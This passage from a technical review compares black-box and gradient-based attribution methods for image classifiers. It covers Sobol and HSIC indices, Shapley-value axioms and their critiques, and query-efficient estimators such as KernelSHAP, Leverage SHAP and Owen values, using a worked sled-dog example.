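With on-off masks, the sled dog's head has a first-order index of 0.46 and a total index of 0.67. The body's total index is 0.39, compared with a first-order index of 0.19, which shows that its effect depends heavily on what else is visible. The harness's two indices are nearly equal, at 0.13 and 0.15.

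| Method | Head | Body | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Linear fit, equal weights | 0.425 | 0.275 | 0.225 |
| Linear fit, LIME's default weights | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| RISE | 0.75 | 0.675 | 0.65 |
| Sobol, first-order | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Sobol, total | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

Variance has no sign, so a region that lowers the score can rank as high as one that raises it. Fel and colleagues offer a signed version that multiplies the total index by the sign of the region's occlusion score. This version misses any region that occlusion misses. The body's occlusion score is 0, so its signed index is also 0, although its unsigned index is 0.39.

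To estimate total indices, the method draws two sets of N masks. For each region, it copies the first set and swaps in that region's values from the second, so any change in the score comes from that region alone. This takes N · (d + 2) forward passes for d regions. Fel and colleagues used a grid of 11 by 11 cells and N = 32, or 3,936 passes, about half the 8,000 they allowed RISE. They also dim regions by varying amounts, drawing the values from a sequence that covers the possibilities more evenly than independent random numbers.

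Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022), in *Making Sense of Dependence*, use the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which measures any statistical dependence between a region's presence and the score. The method considers every pair of masked images. If a region has no influence, pairs that agree on whether to keep it have scores no more alike than pairs that disagree. The estimate from p masked images is

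HSIC_i = trace(K · H · L · H) / (p − 1)²

The table K records which pairs of masks agree on region i, L records how similar their scores are, and H subtracts the averages. HSIC can detect effects that leave the average score unchanged. Suppose the score is always 0.5 when a region is absent, and either 0.1 or 0.9 with equal chance when it is present. HSIC would detect a clear effect that RISE and the unweighted linear fit would miss. Like the Sobol indices, HSIC doesn't show the direction of the effect.

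The HSIC method uses every masked image to score all regions, so the number of passes isn't multiplied by d + 2. Novello and colleagues used 764 passes in a fast version and 1,536 in a more accurate one, on a 7 by 7 grid. For ResNet50, the fast version took about 1 second per image, compared with 5.3 seconds for Sobol, 6.5 for LIME and 8.4 for RISE. These savings depend partly on how generous the settings chosen for each method were. Fel and Vigouroux worked on both the Sobol and HSIC methods, and each comparison comes from the method's own developers.

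HSIC can also score pairs of regions. On a photograph of a puma, the interaction between the left and right whiskers scored 9.2, while the most important single patch, around the eye and forehead, scored 8.2. Novello and colleagues picked such pictures by hand and say that not all images show significant interactions.

### Perturbation methods that need gradients

Editing the image does not make a method black-box. Meaningful Perturbation, by Fong and Vedaldi, searches for one mask that changes the score as much as possible while covering little of the picture. Phang and colleagues write the general problem as finding the mask m that minimises

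λ_out · L_out( f(x · (1 − m)) ) + λ_in · L_in( f(x · m) ) + R(m)

The first term rewards masks whose removal destroys the evidence for the class, and the second rewards masks that preserve that evidence when everything else is removed. R penalises large or ragged masks, and the two λ values set the balance. A mask may contain tens of thousands of values, which these methods adjust by following the gradient of the score back through the classifier. Extremal Perturbations, a later version, fixes the area of the mask and looks for the most influential mask of that size. Fel and colleagues class it as white-box and measured its running time at 26 seconds per image, twice as long as RISE.

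Neural networks are sensitive to small, carefully chosen changes in the input, and Phang and colleagues warn that an optimiser can find a mask that exploits this without marking any meaningful region. Random masks largely avoid this risk. One remedy is to train optimised masks against many versions of the classifier, but Phang and colleagues caution that the resulting map shows what any such classifier might use and may not adequately explain a particular one.

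Other researchers train a network to predict the mask. Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Classify*, trained an "Explainer" that takes in an image and returns a mask for every class in one forward pass. Training sends gradients back through the classifier, so the "black box" in the paper's subtitle refers to the classifier's opacity, not to the user's access. Training also uses the classifier's training images and their true labels. Once trained, the Explainer produces masks without querying the classifier. This makes it very fast, but for a new image it only predicts which regions matter to the classifier and doesn't measure their effect.

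### Sources of error

**Mask resolution.** A RISE cell is 32 pixels wide on a standard image. An object 15 pixels wide disappears together with its surroundings, so the map spreads its importance over the neighbouring area. When a dog fills the frame, a random mask leaves about half of it visible, so the score may hardly change. Petsiuk and colleagues report that RISE maps are sometimes noisy, especially when objects vary in size. A finer grid requires more model passes. With N = 32, the Sobol method needs 1,632 passes for a 7 by 7 grid and 6,336 for a 14 by 14 grid.

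Suppose RISE scored the three sled dog regions using randomly drawn masks instead of all eight sets of regions. The body's true score is 0.025 higher than the harness's, but with 100 masks the standard error of the estimated gap is about 0.085, so the harness would score higher in nearly two out of five runs. Making the gap twice its standard error would take about 4,600 masks. An unweighted linear fit would need only about 400, because it accounts for the overall level of the score and for the other regions, both of which add noise to RISE's estimates.

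Published measurements of this noise seem to conflict. Petsiuk and colleagues ran RISE three times on each of two networks and found standard deviations between 0.0005 and 0.0025 in their two ImageNet benchmark scores, which run from 0 to 1. Fel and colleagues compared the maps themselves. For 500 images, they measured the rank correlation between each map and one that the same method made from 10,000 passes. This correlation equals 1 when both maps rank the regions identically.

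| Forward passes | RISE | Sobol |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.65 | 0.8 |
| 7,000 | 0.73 | 0.97 |

The two results are compatible, because a benchmark averaged over thousands of images can stay steady while individual maps change. RISE's reference map is noisy, which lowers its correlation somewhat. Still, a RISE map made with close to the recommended number of masks doesn't give a stable ranking of regions. High agreement shows only that a method has converged, possibly on a misleading map.

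Garreau and Mardaoui proved that LIME's coefficients converge as the number of samples grows. Their proof requires a number of samples that increases with the seventh power of the number of superpixels and with exp(4/ν²), where ν is the kernel width. At the default width, the exponential factor alone is about 6 × 10²⁷. Real images need far fewer samples than this worst-case bound, but the bound doesn't show that the default of 1,000 is enough.

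**Uninformative samples.** If hiding half the image almost always destroys the prediction, most samples score near zero and tell the fit little about which regions matter. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* attributes poor LIME maps to such unbalanced scores and proposes stratified sampling as a remedy. Fel and colleagues had a similar problem when explaining a film-review classifier. Removing half the words at random often deleted the critical ones, and the Sobol method did worse than removing one word at a time. When they removed only about 5% of the words, the two methods performed about equally well.

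**Superpixel borders.** Suppose the segmentation algorithm misses the edge between the dog's body and its harness and merges them. An unweighted fit then gives the merged region 0.5 and the head 0.4, so the head falls from first place to second although the model hasn't changed. *LIMEcraft* reports that on medical images LIME favoured sharp boundaries between superpixels. The usual algorithm groups pixels by colour and position, which may suit photographs better than other material. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) examines alternative algorithms on biological images, and *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) does the same for scanned pages, where colour may not help much in deciding which marks belong together.

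## The Shapley value of an image region

Occlusion gives the sled dog's body a score of 0 because it tests the body only while the head and harness are visible. The Shapley value is a weighted average of a region's effect on the score across every possible combination of the other regions. The weights make the regions' values add up to the score of the complete picture.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953 for cooperative games, in which players earn a payoff together and have to divide it fairly. For an image, the players are regions and the payoff is the value function v(S). *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) lists superpixels, patches, object proposals and semantic masks as possible players. It credits SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a framework Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, with making such attributions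 standard.

Suppose someone reveals the regions one at a time, in random order. A region's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the score when its turn comes. For n regions,

φ(i) = Σ_S [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain region i. The fraction is the share of all n! orders in which exactly the regions in S come before i. The sled dog picture has six orders.

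| Order of revealing | Head adds | Body adds | Harness adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| head, body, harness | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| head, harness, body | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| body, head, harness | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| body, harness, head | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| harness, head, body | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 |
| harness, body, head | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.417 | 0.267 | 0.217 |

Before rounding, the averages sum to 0.9, the score of the complete picture. Occlusion's scores of 0.2, 0 and 0.3 sum to 0.5, because occlusion measures only what each region adds when it comes last. The body adds nothing in the three orders where the head comes before it, but it adds 0.5 or 0.6 in the other three, so its average is positive.

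The linear fit with equal weights gave similar numbers (0.425, 0.275 and 0.225) because it averages the same marginal contributions. Game theorists call this equally weighted average the Banzhaf value. The three values add up to 0.925, which is more than the model's score.

### Four axioms and one solution

Shapley's argument for his formula was that no other rule satisfies a short list of requirements, or axioms.

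Efficiency requires the values to add up to v(all) − v(none). If the blank grey picture scored 0.05 instead of 0, the three regions' values would add up to 0.85. Symmetry requires equal values for two regions that add the same amount to every set, such as two stretches of harness strap that the model treats as interchangeable. The dummy axiom gives zero to a region that never changes the score, such as a patch of sky that the model ignores. A region can also get zero because its helpful and harmful effects cancel out on average. Linearity requires that if two classifiers' scores are averaged, each region's value is the average of its values for the two classifiers.

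The proof that only one rule satisfies these axioms starts by breaking v into pieces. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, call these pieces Harsanyi dividends, after the economist John Harsanyi. A set's dividend is the part of its score that its smaller subsets don't account for. In the sled dog example, the single regions have dividends of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1. Head and body together have a dividend of −0.5, because they score 0.6 together and their separate scores add up to 1.1. The dividend is 0.2 for head and harness, 0.1 for body and harness, and −0.1 for all three.

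Each dividend can be treated as a small game that is worth the dividend when every region in its set is visible and zero otherwise. The regions in the set are symmetric, so they share the whole dividend equally, and all other regions are dummies that get nothing. By linearity, a region's Shapley value is the sum of its shares. The head gets 0.6 − 0.25 + 0.1 − 0.033 = 0.417, where −0.25 is its half of the overlap with the body.

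Dropping any one axiom allows rules other than the Shapley value. Occlusion satisfies every axiom except efficiency. Always revealing the head first, then the body and then the harness gives them 0.6, 0 and 0.3, which violates only symmetry. Splitting the 0.9 equally among all regions that have any effect gives each 0.3 and violates only linearity.

The guarantees hold for exact Shapley values but can fail for approximations. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) set a network's weights by hand so that it counted pixels of certain colours and every such pixel mattered equally. DeepSHAP, an approximation that works through the network's layers, gave some of these pixels positive scores and similar neighbouring pixels negative ones.

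### The axioms do not choose v

For a given v, the Shapley value is the only measure of importance that satisfies the axioms, which is the argument for treating it as the right one. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, object that someone must first choose v. Each way of removing regions defines a different game with its own Shapley values.

Black filling raised the score for head and body to 0.8. If every other score stays the same, the Shapley values become 0.45, 0.3 and 0.15. They still sum to 0.9 and satisfy every axiom, but the harness's Shapley value falls by nearly a third.

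The axioms can also hold for v while failing for the model. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a function of x and y that equals y². In their data, both inputs are nearly always small, and both equal 5 in the one rare case being explained. If v averages over plausible values of the missing inputs, knowing either input is enough to identify the rare case, so each gets half the credit, about 11.25, even though the function ignores x. The snow that the classifier ignored gets credit for the same reason. In a test on diabetes data, this version gave non-zero values to seven features that a linear model didn't use.

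Another problem is that taking these averages directly from the training data can give every feature the same Shapley value. This happens when none of an input's feature values occurs in any other example, because any single feature then identifies the example. It would happen with almost any training photograph, since another photograph is unlikely to contain exactly the same pixels in the same place. The averages therefore require some smoothing or a generative model, and the choice affects the result.

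Sundararajan and Najmi propose replacing missing features with values from one fixed baseline, such as a grey image. They prove that this version, Baseline Shapley, is the only method that satisfies linearity, the dummy axiom (an input that the model ignores gets no credit), symmetry and two further axioms about how features are scaled and how attributions respond to larger feature values. The method is unique only for a given baseline, so grey and black baselines can give different attributions.

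Among the defenders who have replied, Covert and colleagues try to settle the choice of v by arguing for conditional averaging, the version that credits the snow. Il Idrissi and colleagues accept that the axioms govern only how the scores are combined, and conclude that choosing v matters more than choosing the Shapley value. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method makes assumptions and that researchers should report theirs, including the value function. The last two replies defend Shapley values as a summary of a stated v, which is a weaker claim than that the axioms identify the correct importance scores.

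### How credit is divided when regions overlap

Even after v is chosen, the way credit is divided can mislead. Il Idrissi and colleagues use the Shapley value to divide the output variance of a model that adds two independent inputs, X₁ and X₂, and ignores a third, X₃, which is correlated with X₁. At a correlation of 0.8, X₁ gets 0.34, X₂ gets 0.5 and the unused X₃ gets 0.16, all of it taken from X₁'s share. Another efficient rule, proportional marginal effects, gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0. When masked image regions are filled with a fixed grey, correlations in the data don't affect v, but regions can still be redundant for the model, as the head and body are.

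Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, question whether people want credit divided in this way. Their example is a beetle whose wings grow long at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. People tend to prefer temperature as the explanation, because it is necessary while neither mutation is. Kumar and colleagues see this preference as contrary to splitting the credit additively, but the two conflict only partly. If the beetle has both mutations and the payoff is 1 for long wings, the Shapley value is 2/3 for temperature and 1/6 for each mutation. Temperature therefore ranks first, matching the preferred explanation, although the mutations still get a share.

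Averaging is a bigger problem when a region's effect changes sign. In *Seeing Through Distractions*, Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026) study regions that raise the score when little else is visible but lower it in the full picture. For one photograph of a stove, the model's raw score for "stove" was 9.00 when a large part of the picture was visible without the fire. Adding the fire lowered the score to 7.80, yet the fire's Shapley value was 3.60. Similarly, a US flag on a flagpole lowered a score from 9.87 to 7.05 but had a Shapley value of 3.76.

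Nagarajan and colleagues compare these values with the least core, another solution from game theory. It also divides the full score, but it minimises the largest amount by which any set of regions gets less than it would score alone. It gave the fire 0.85 and the flag 1.77. The least core doesn't always give a single answer. In the sled dog example, it gives the body 0.25 and the head anything from 0.35 to 0.45, and the harness gets the rest.

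Nagarajan and colleagues selected natural images in which the effect reversed, so their results don't show how common such regions are. The fire's Shapley value is correctly calculated, because the fire does help in many partial pictures. A user can measure its effect on the complete picture with one extra query, by occluding the whole fire. Nagarajan and colleagues present the least core as a complement to the Shapley value.

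### Do linearity and efficiency mean anything for an explanation?

Kumar and colleagues argue that linearity is included as an axiom mainly for mathematical reasons. The sum of two games has no obvious meaning for someone asking about one prediction, and they quote a game theory textbook that calls the axiom "not nearly so innocent as the other two". Without linearity, as the equal split showed, a rule can satisfy the remaining axioms and still give almost no information about which regions matter more.

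They also argue that the Shapley value is uninformative for some non-linear models. If a model multiplies independent inputs that each average zero, every input gets the same value, even if one is far larger than the rest. This objection is weaker for image regions, which are either visible or hidden. If a detector responds only when all four wheels of a car are visible, giving each wheel a quarter of the credit seems reasonable.

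Sundararajan and Najmi defend linearity by arguing that an attribution forces a linear summary onto the model, so it should preserve any linear structure already there. Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, instead proves uniqueness without assuming linearity. The proof uses efficiency, symmetry, a requirement that missing features get zero, and consistency. Consistency means that if a region adds at least as much to every set under one model as under another, its value must be at least as high under the first model. This is easier to motivate than a rule about adding games together. The four requirements together imply linearity, so anyone who rejects linearity must reject at least one of them.

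Lundberg and Lee claimed that symmetry was unnecessary in this version. Van Batenburg gives a counterexample, as Sundararajan and Najmi did earlier. Revealing the regions in one fixed order satisfies the other three requirements but gives values different from the Shapley values.

*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) repeats an objection to efficiency, that forcing importances to add up may be undesirable when variables are correlated or interact. The head alone scores 0.6 and the body alone 0.5, so no division of 0.9 can give both regions their full scores and leave anything for the harness. Kumar and colleagues point out that efficiency also fixes what the explanation compares the prediction with. With masking, the values account for the difference between 0.9 and the score of a blank picture, which may not be the comparison the user wanted.

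Il Idrissi and colleagues nevertheless regard efficiency as the one axiom worth keeping, because it ties the attributions to the quantity the user wants to explain. But many rules are efficient, including any that credits each region with the change it makes when regions are added in a fixed order, and any weighted average of such rules. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) uses this freedom to include causal knowledge, for example by averaging only over orders in which causes come before their effects. Image regions seldom have a natural order, which is a practical reason to treat all orders alike but doesn't prove that the result measures importance.

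*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) constructs functions for which an irrelevant feature has a non-zero Shapley value while a relevant one has zero. These examples show that Shapley values don't always reflect relevance, but they don't establish how often image maps are wrong. Kumar and colleagues also cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment.

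### Splitting one region changes the others

The axioms take the list of players as given, but Kumar and colleagues show that adding an exact copy of one feature to a model's inputs changes the values of the other features, even though the predictions stay the same.

The same thing can happen when someone redraws a region's border. Suppose a finer segmentation splits the dog's body into a front half and a rear half, and either half is enough to have the full effect of the body. The four regions have 16 subsets, with these scores:

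| Other regions visible | No body | Front half only | Rear half only | Both halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| head | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| harness | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| head and harness | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The first and last columns contain the original eight scores, so the model and the photograph are unchanged. But the head's Shapley value falls from 0.417 to 0.325, the harness's rises slightly to 0.225, and each half of the body gets 0.175. In a random order, some part of the body is now more likely to appear before the head, and the head then adds less to the score.

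The body as a whole now has a value of 0.35 and overtakes the head. But a map that colours each region separately shows each half of the body as less important than the harness, which used to rank below the body.

How much the values change depends on what half a body does for the score.

| Effect of one half of the body | Head | Body, both halves | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body not split | 0.417 | 0.267 | 0.217 |
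| As large as the whole body's | 0.325 | 0.350 | 0.225 |
| Half as large, whatever else is visible | 0.417 | 0.267 | 0.217 |
| None unless the other half is visible | 0.508 | 0.183 | 0.208 |

Splitting the body in two doesn't change its total credit here when each half contributes half of the whole body's effect. If either half alone can produce the full effect, the body's share rises and the head's falls. The reverse happens if the effect requires both halves. A user who sees only the finished map can't tell which case applies.

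*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) lists consistency under redundancy as an axiom and argues that exact Shapley explanations violate it in general. Kumar and colleagues warn that, in practice, two audits of effectively the same model could produce different numbers because one counts two related features separately and the other counts only one.

One remedy is to keep related regions next to each other in the order. If the two halves of the body always stay together, the head and harness keep their original values of 0.417 and 0.217, and the halves share the body's 0.267. Owen values extend this idea to groups within groups. In *ShapBPT*, Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026) build such a hierarchy by repeatedly merging neighbouring areas with similar colours, and split areas where the attribution is large. They contrast this with LIME, where a poor segmentation can't be corrected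 once LIME has started.

The grouping still affects the values. The harness gets 0.2 if a two-way hierarchy first separates it from the dog, and 0.225 if the hierarchy first separates the body from the head and harness. Rashid and colleagues compared their hierarchy with one that repeatedly cuts the image into rectangles, and the two produced different maps of the same photograph. Their hierarchy's map followed the outlines of objects more closely, but a model may not divide a picture where the colours change.

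## Estimating Shapley values with a limited number of queries

Computing an exact Shapley value requires the model's score for every set of regions. This takes eight forward passes for the three sled dog regions, 65,536 for sixteen regions, and 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, for the 64 regions of an 8 by 8 grid. Users with more than about twenty regions therefore score only a sample of the sets and estimate the Shapley values from those scores.

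### Permutation sampling

The simplest estimator follows the definition of the Shapley value directly:

1. Shuffle the regions into a random order.
2. Start from the fully masked picture and reveal the regions in that order, running the model after each one.
3. Credit each region with the change in the score when it appeared.
4. Repeat with new random orders and average each region's credits.

Suppose the first order for the sled dog picture is body, harness, head. The score rises from 0 to 0.5, then to 0.7 and 0.9, so the body gets 0.5, the harness 0.2 and the head 0.2. These credits add up to 0.9, as they do in every order, but they are far from the exact values of 0.267, 0.217 and 0.417.

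The standard error of a region's estimate is the standard deviation of its credit across orders, divided by the square root of the number of orders. The head's credit varies between 0.1 and 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.26, so its standard error is 0.026 after 100 orders and 0.013 after 400. The Shapley values of the body and harness differ by only 0.05, and it takes about 150 orders to reduce the standard error of that difference to 0.025, half its size.

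With 64 regions, each order requires 63 new forward passes, because the blank and complete pictures need scoring only once. 150 orders therefore require 9,450 passes. *PolySHAP* (2026) points out that the method needs many passes partly because each score contributes to at most two regions' estimates. In the order above, the score of 0.7 for body and harness affects only the credits of the harness and the head.

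### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced KernelSHAP, which uses every score to estimate every region's value. Like LIME, it fits a weighted linear model to the scores of masked images, but it chooses the weights so that the coefficients of the complete fit are exactly the Shapley values. With M regions, a set of s regions gets the weight

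π(s) = (M − 1) / ( C(M, s) · s · (M − s) )

where C(M, s) is the number of sets of that size. The formula gives infinite weight to the blank and complete pictures, so the fit has to match both exactly. The Shapley values φ(i) are then the numbers that minimise

Σ_S π(|S|) · ( v(S) − v(none) − Σ_{i in S} φ(i) )²

over all the other sets, provided that they add up to v(all) − v(none). Lundberg and Lee discovered while preparing their paper that econometricians had already published an equivalent formulation.

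The sled dog example is small enough to solve by hand. Sets of one and two regions all have the weight 1/3, so the weights make no difference. The head's score alone would give φ(H) = 0.6. The values must add up to 0.9, so the linear model predicts 0.9 − φ(H) for the body and harness together. Their actual score is 0.7, which would give φ(H) = 0.2. The best compromise between 0.6 and 0.2 is their average, 0.4. The same calculation gives 0.25 for the body and 0.2 for the harness. These three numbers add up to 0.85 instead of 0.9, and least squares spreads the missing 0.05 equally among them. The results are 0.417, 0.267 and 0.217, which are the exact Shapley values.

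With more regions, the weights vary enormously:

| Regions kept, out of 64 | LIME's default weight for one set | KernelSHAP's weight for one set | Share of KernelSHAP's total weight held by all sets of this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.016 | 10.7% |
| 32 | 0.50 | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.7% |
| 63 | 1.00 | 0.016 | 10.7% |

Very small and very large sets get the most weight mainly because there are so few of them. The Shapley value gives each set size the same total influence on a region's average, but only 64 sets contain a single region, while about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ contain 32. Half of KernelSHAP's total weight falls on pictures that keep at most five of the 64 regions or at least 59.

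LIME's weight for a masked image rises steadily with the share of the picture that remains, so a nearly complete picture gets about 450 times the weight of a nearly blank one. KernelSHAP weights the two equally. Lundberg and Lee object that LIME's weights come from a rule of thumb, so its coefficients generally differ from the Shapley values.

KernelSHAP can't query every set either, so it draws sets at random, with probabilities proportional to their weights, and fits the linear model to those. *Shapley Values* (2025) proves that if every region added a fixed amount to the score, the fit would be exact once the sampled sets were varied enough to determine all the coefficients. More samples are needed only because regions interact, as the head and body do.

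Lundberg and Lee compared KernelSHAP with permutation sampling on two decision trees, one using 10 features and the other using 3 of 100. Across 200 repeats of each estimate, KernelSHAP needed fewer model evaluations to reach the same accuracy. For images of handwritten digits, though, they used 50,000 samples per explanation.

Solving a regression on a random sample can introduce bias, so that the average over many runs misses the true value. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, built a provably unbiased version and ran both versions 250 times on a prediction about a person's income. They recommend the original because it had almost no bias and much less variance. They also show how to estimate the remaining uncertainty during sampling, so that a user can stop at a chosen precision instead of guessing how many queries to make.

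### Querying opposite sets together

Covert and Lee also suggest paired sampling, which queries each set together with its complement, the set of all the other regions. If the sample includes the set with only the head, it also includes the set with the body and harness.

Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why this helps. They prove that Shapley values depend only on the differences v(S) − v(complement of S). In the sled dog example, the head scores 0.6 and its complement 0.7. Raising both scores by 0.1 would leave all three Shapley values unchanged. An estimator that queries the head without its complement can't separate this shared rise from a real contribution by the head, so the rise adds noise to the estimate, whereas in a paired sample it cancels out.

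Permutation sampling can use the same idea by following each order with its reverse. Averaging over the order body, harness, head and its reverse gives 0.4 for the head and 0.25 each for the body and the harness. Across all such pairs, the standard deviation of the head's estimate is 0.024, compared with 0.18 for two independent orders. The improvement is this large because averaging an order with its reverse splits the overlap between any two regions equally, as the Shapley value does. Only effects that involve three or more regions still cause error, and the sled dog picture has just one, with a dividend of −0.1.

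Larger models have more of these higher-order effects, so the gain is usually smaller. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, found that pairing cut the squared error of their estimator by a factor of roughly four or more at every sample size they tried. Fumagalli and colleagues caution that pairing isn't guaranteed to help, because it halves the number of independently chosen sets, though unpaired sampling did worse on every dataset they tested. Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *Adalina*, work out when pairing helps for a family of unbiased estimators.

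### Choosing sets and guaranteeing accuracy

KernelSHAP samples sets according to their weight in the regression, but a set's effect on the estimate also depends on how many regions it keeps. At equal weight, an image that keeps half the regions affects the coefficients more than one that keeps a single region. A leverage score measures the combined effect of weight and set size, and is high when few other data points could replace the one in question.

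Musco and Witter prove that the leverage score of a set of s regions is 1/C(n, s), where n is the number of regions, so the total leverage is the same for every set size. Their method, Leverage SHAP, picks a size uniformly at random from 1 to n − 1, then a random set of that size. It corrects the weights so that the regression still estimates the Shapley values. With 64 regions, about 16% of its samples keep at most five regions or at least 59, compared with half of KernelSHAP's samples.

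They also prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the squared distance between the estimated and exact values is at most ε · γ times the sum of the squared exact values. The number of queries needed grows as n · log(n/δ) + n/(εδ), which is close to proportional to the number of regions, n.

The factor γ measures how badly the exact Shapley values predict the scores of individual sets, relative to how much the values differ from one another. It is about 5 in the sled dog example because the head and body are redundant, so no three fixed contributions fit the scores well. Musco and Witter find that the errors of regression-based estimators grow with γ in practice. Their theorem leaves its constant unspecified, so a user can't use it to calculate how many queries a particular picture needs. They also note that the proof doesn't strictly cover their released code, which fixes the number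 of sets of each size in advance.

The experiments on Leverage SHAP used tree-based models, whose exact Shapley values can be computed quickly, on eight tabular datasets. With ten queries per feature on the largest dataset, the average squared error, relative to the sum of the squared exact values, was 0.118 for basic KernelSHAP. It was 0.023 for the optimised version in the shap software library, which uses pairing and avoids repeated sets, and 0.014 for Leverage SHAP. The square root of 0.014 is about 0.12, so even the best of these estimates was typically off by about 12% of the overall size of the values.

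*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) derives sample sizes sufficient for its error analysis, which grow as n · log⁴ n for KernelSHAP and n · log² n for Leverage SHAP. Li and colleagues give an algorithm that keeps total error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, with a number of queries that grows as (n/ε²) · log(1/δ), so halving the error still takes four times as many queries.

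#### Results on images

Results for tree-based models may not carry over to image networks. Fumagalli and colleagues included a vision transformer in their tests. They divided its input into a 4 by 4 grid so that they could compute the exact Shapley values from all 65,536 sets of cells. Each estimator had about 1,700 queries.

| Estimator | Mean squared error on the image model |
|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 12 × 10⁻⁵ |
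| Leverage SHAP | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| OddSHAP | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Regression MSR | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

The squared error of permutation sampling is inversely proportional to the number of orders sampled, so the method would need about twelve times as many queries, roughly 20,000, to match Regression MSR. That is almost a third of the number needed to query every set.

OddSHAP, Fumagalli and colleagues' method, queries sets in pairs and uses decision trees to find the most important interactions among regions. It then includes those interactions in the regression, except the ones that cancel out of the Shapley value. Regression MSR trains a model, usually decision trees, to predict v(S), computes that model's Shapley values and corrects them using its prediction errors. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) reports that Regression MSR can be less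 accurate when there are few samples or the scores have little structure to learn. *Verified SHAP* (2026), which computes exact values for neural networks, found that a tree-based version of Regression MSR was volatile across datasets. It also confirmed that Leverage SHAP beats KernelSHAP.

Fumagalli and colleagues also tested a method that ignores interactions among five or more features. It did best on most of the tree-based models, but on the vision transformer its error was more than four times that of permutation sampling. They conclude that interactions among many features remain important in deep networks, so an estimator's accuracy on tabular data is weak evidence of its accuracy on photographs.

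Another way to save queries is to use earlier scores to choose the next set. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) fits a statistical model to the scores so far and chooses the pair of opposite sets expected to most reduce uncertainty about the Shapley values. Across 14 test problems, it matched the accuracy of its strongest competitor, OddSHAP, with as few as half the queries. It had the lowest error almost every time on a ResNet18 with 14 regions, but was less dominant on a model built on DINOv2, a vision transformer.

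Choosing sets this way takes computing time. *ShaplEIG* (2026) took 18 hours for 2,048 queries on a problem with 101 features, while ShapleyOG, which speeds up the same method, took less than a minute. Rundel and colleagues found that their method was the most accurate for a given total running time if each query took at least a tenth of a second. With queries of a hundredth of a second, OddSHAP was faster. Adaptive selection is most attractive when a commercial service charges for every query, but each choice depends on earlier answers, which limits how many queries can run in parallel.

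### Saving queries by grouping regions

Owen values also reduce the number of sets to query, because they average only over orders that keep grouped regions next to each other. If the hierarchy first separates the harness from the dog's head and body, four of the six orders remain, and averaging over them gives 0.425 for the head, 0.275 for the body and 0.2 for the harness.

The reduction in queries grows quickly with the number of regions. Suppose a grid of 64 regions is halved repeatedly until every region stands alone. Each time a group splits, both halves must be scored separately under every combination of larger neighbouring groups being entirely visible or entirely hidden. The first split requires 2 scores, the next level 8, then 32, and so on. Including the blank and complete pictures, the total is 2,732 forward passes, compared with 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for exact Shapley values. Doubling the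 number of regions multiplies the number of passes by about four.

The partition explainer in the shap library works this way. For images, its default hierarchy cuts the picture into ever smaller rectangles. When there are too few queries for a complete calculation, the explainer prioritizes splitting the groups that affect the score most and leaves the others whole. A large area of plain sky may then need only a few queries, while the dog's head gets detailed scores. But if a group contains two regions whose opposite effects cancel, the explainer may never split it.

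Owen values need only black-box access, but they are defined slightly differently from Shapley values. The harness's 0.2 is its exact Owen value for this hierarchy, so more queries won't bring it closer to its Shapley value of 0.217. Anyone comparing an Owen map with a KernelSHAP map of the same picture should expect some disagreement, even with unlimited queries.

### Training a network to predict Shapley values

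All the methods so far repeat the estimation from scratch for each image. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and Covert, 2021) instead trains a second network, the explainer, to estimate the Shapley values of a new image in a single forward pass.

Training doesn't require exact Shapley values. Each step masks a random set of regions in a training image and gets the original model's score for the result. It then adjusts the explainer so that the values it gives the visible regions add up more closely to that score. This is KernelSHAP's regression, but with one network fitted across many images. Training uses the original model's scores and not its gradients, so in principle someone with black-box access could train an explainer, given suitable images and a very large number of queries.

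Jethani and colleagues report accurate estimates on tabular and image data, and speedups of several orders of magnitude over methods that treat each input separately. Those speedups apply only after the explainer has been trained. If training took 3 million queries and a sampling method needed 2,000 per image, the explainer would start saving queries after 1,500 images. It could suit a hospital that explains every scan, but an auditor with a hundred images would need fewer queries with sampling.

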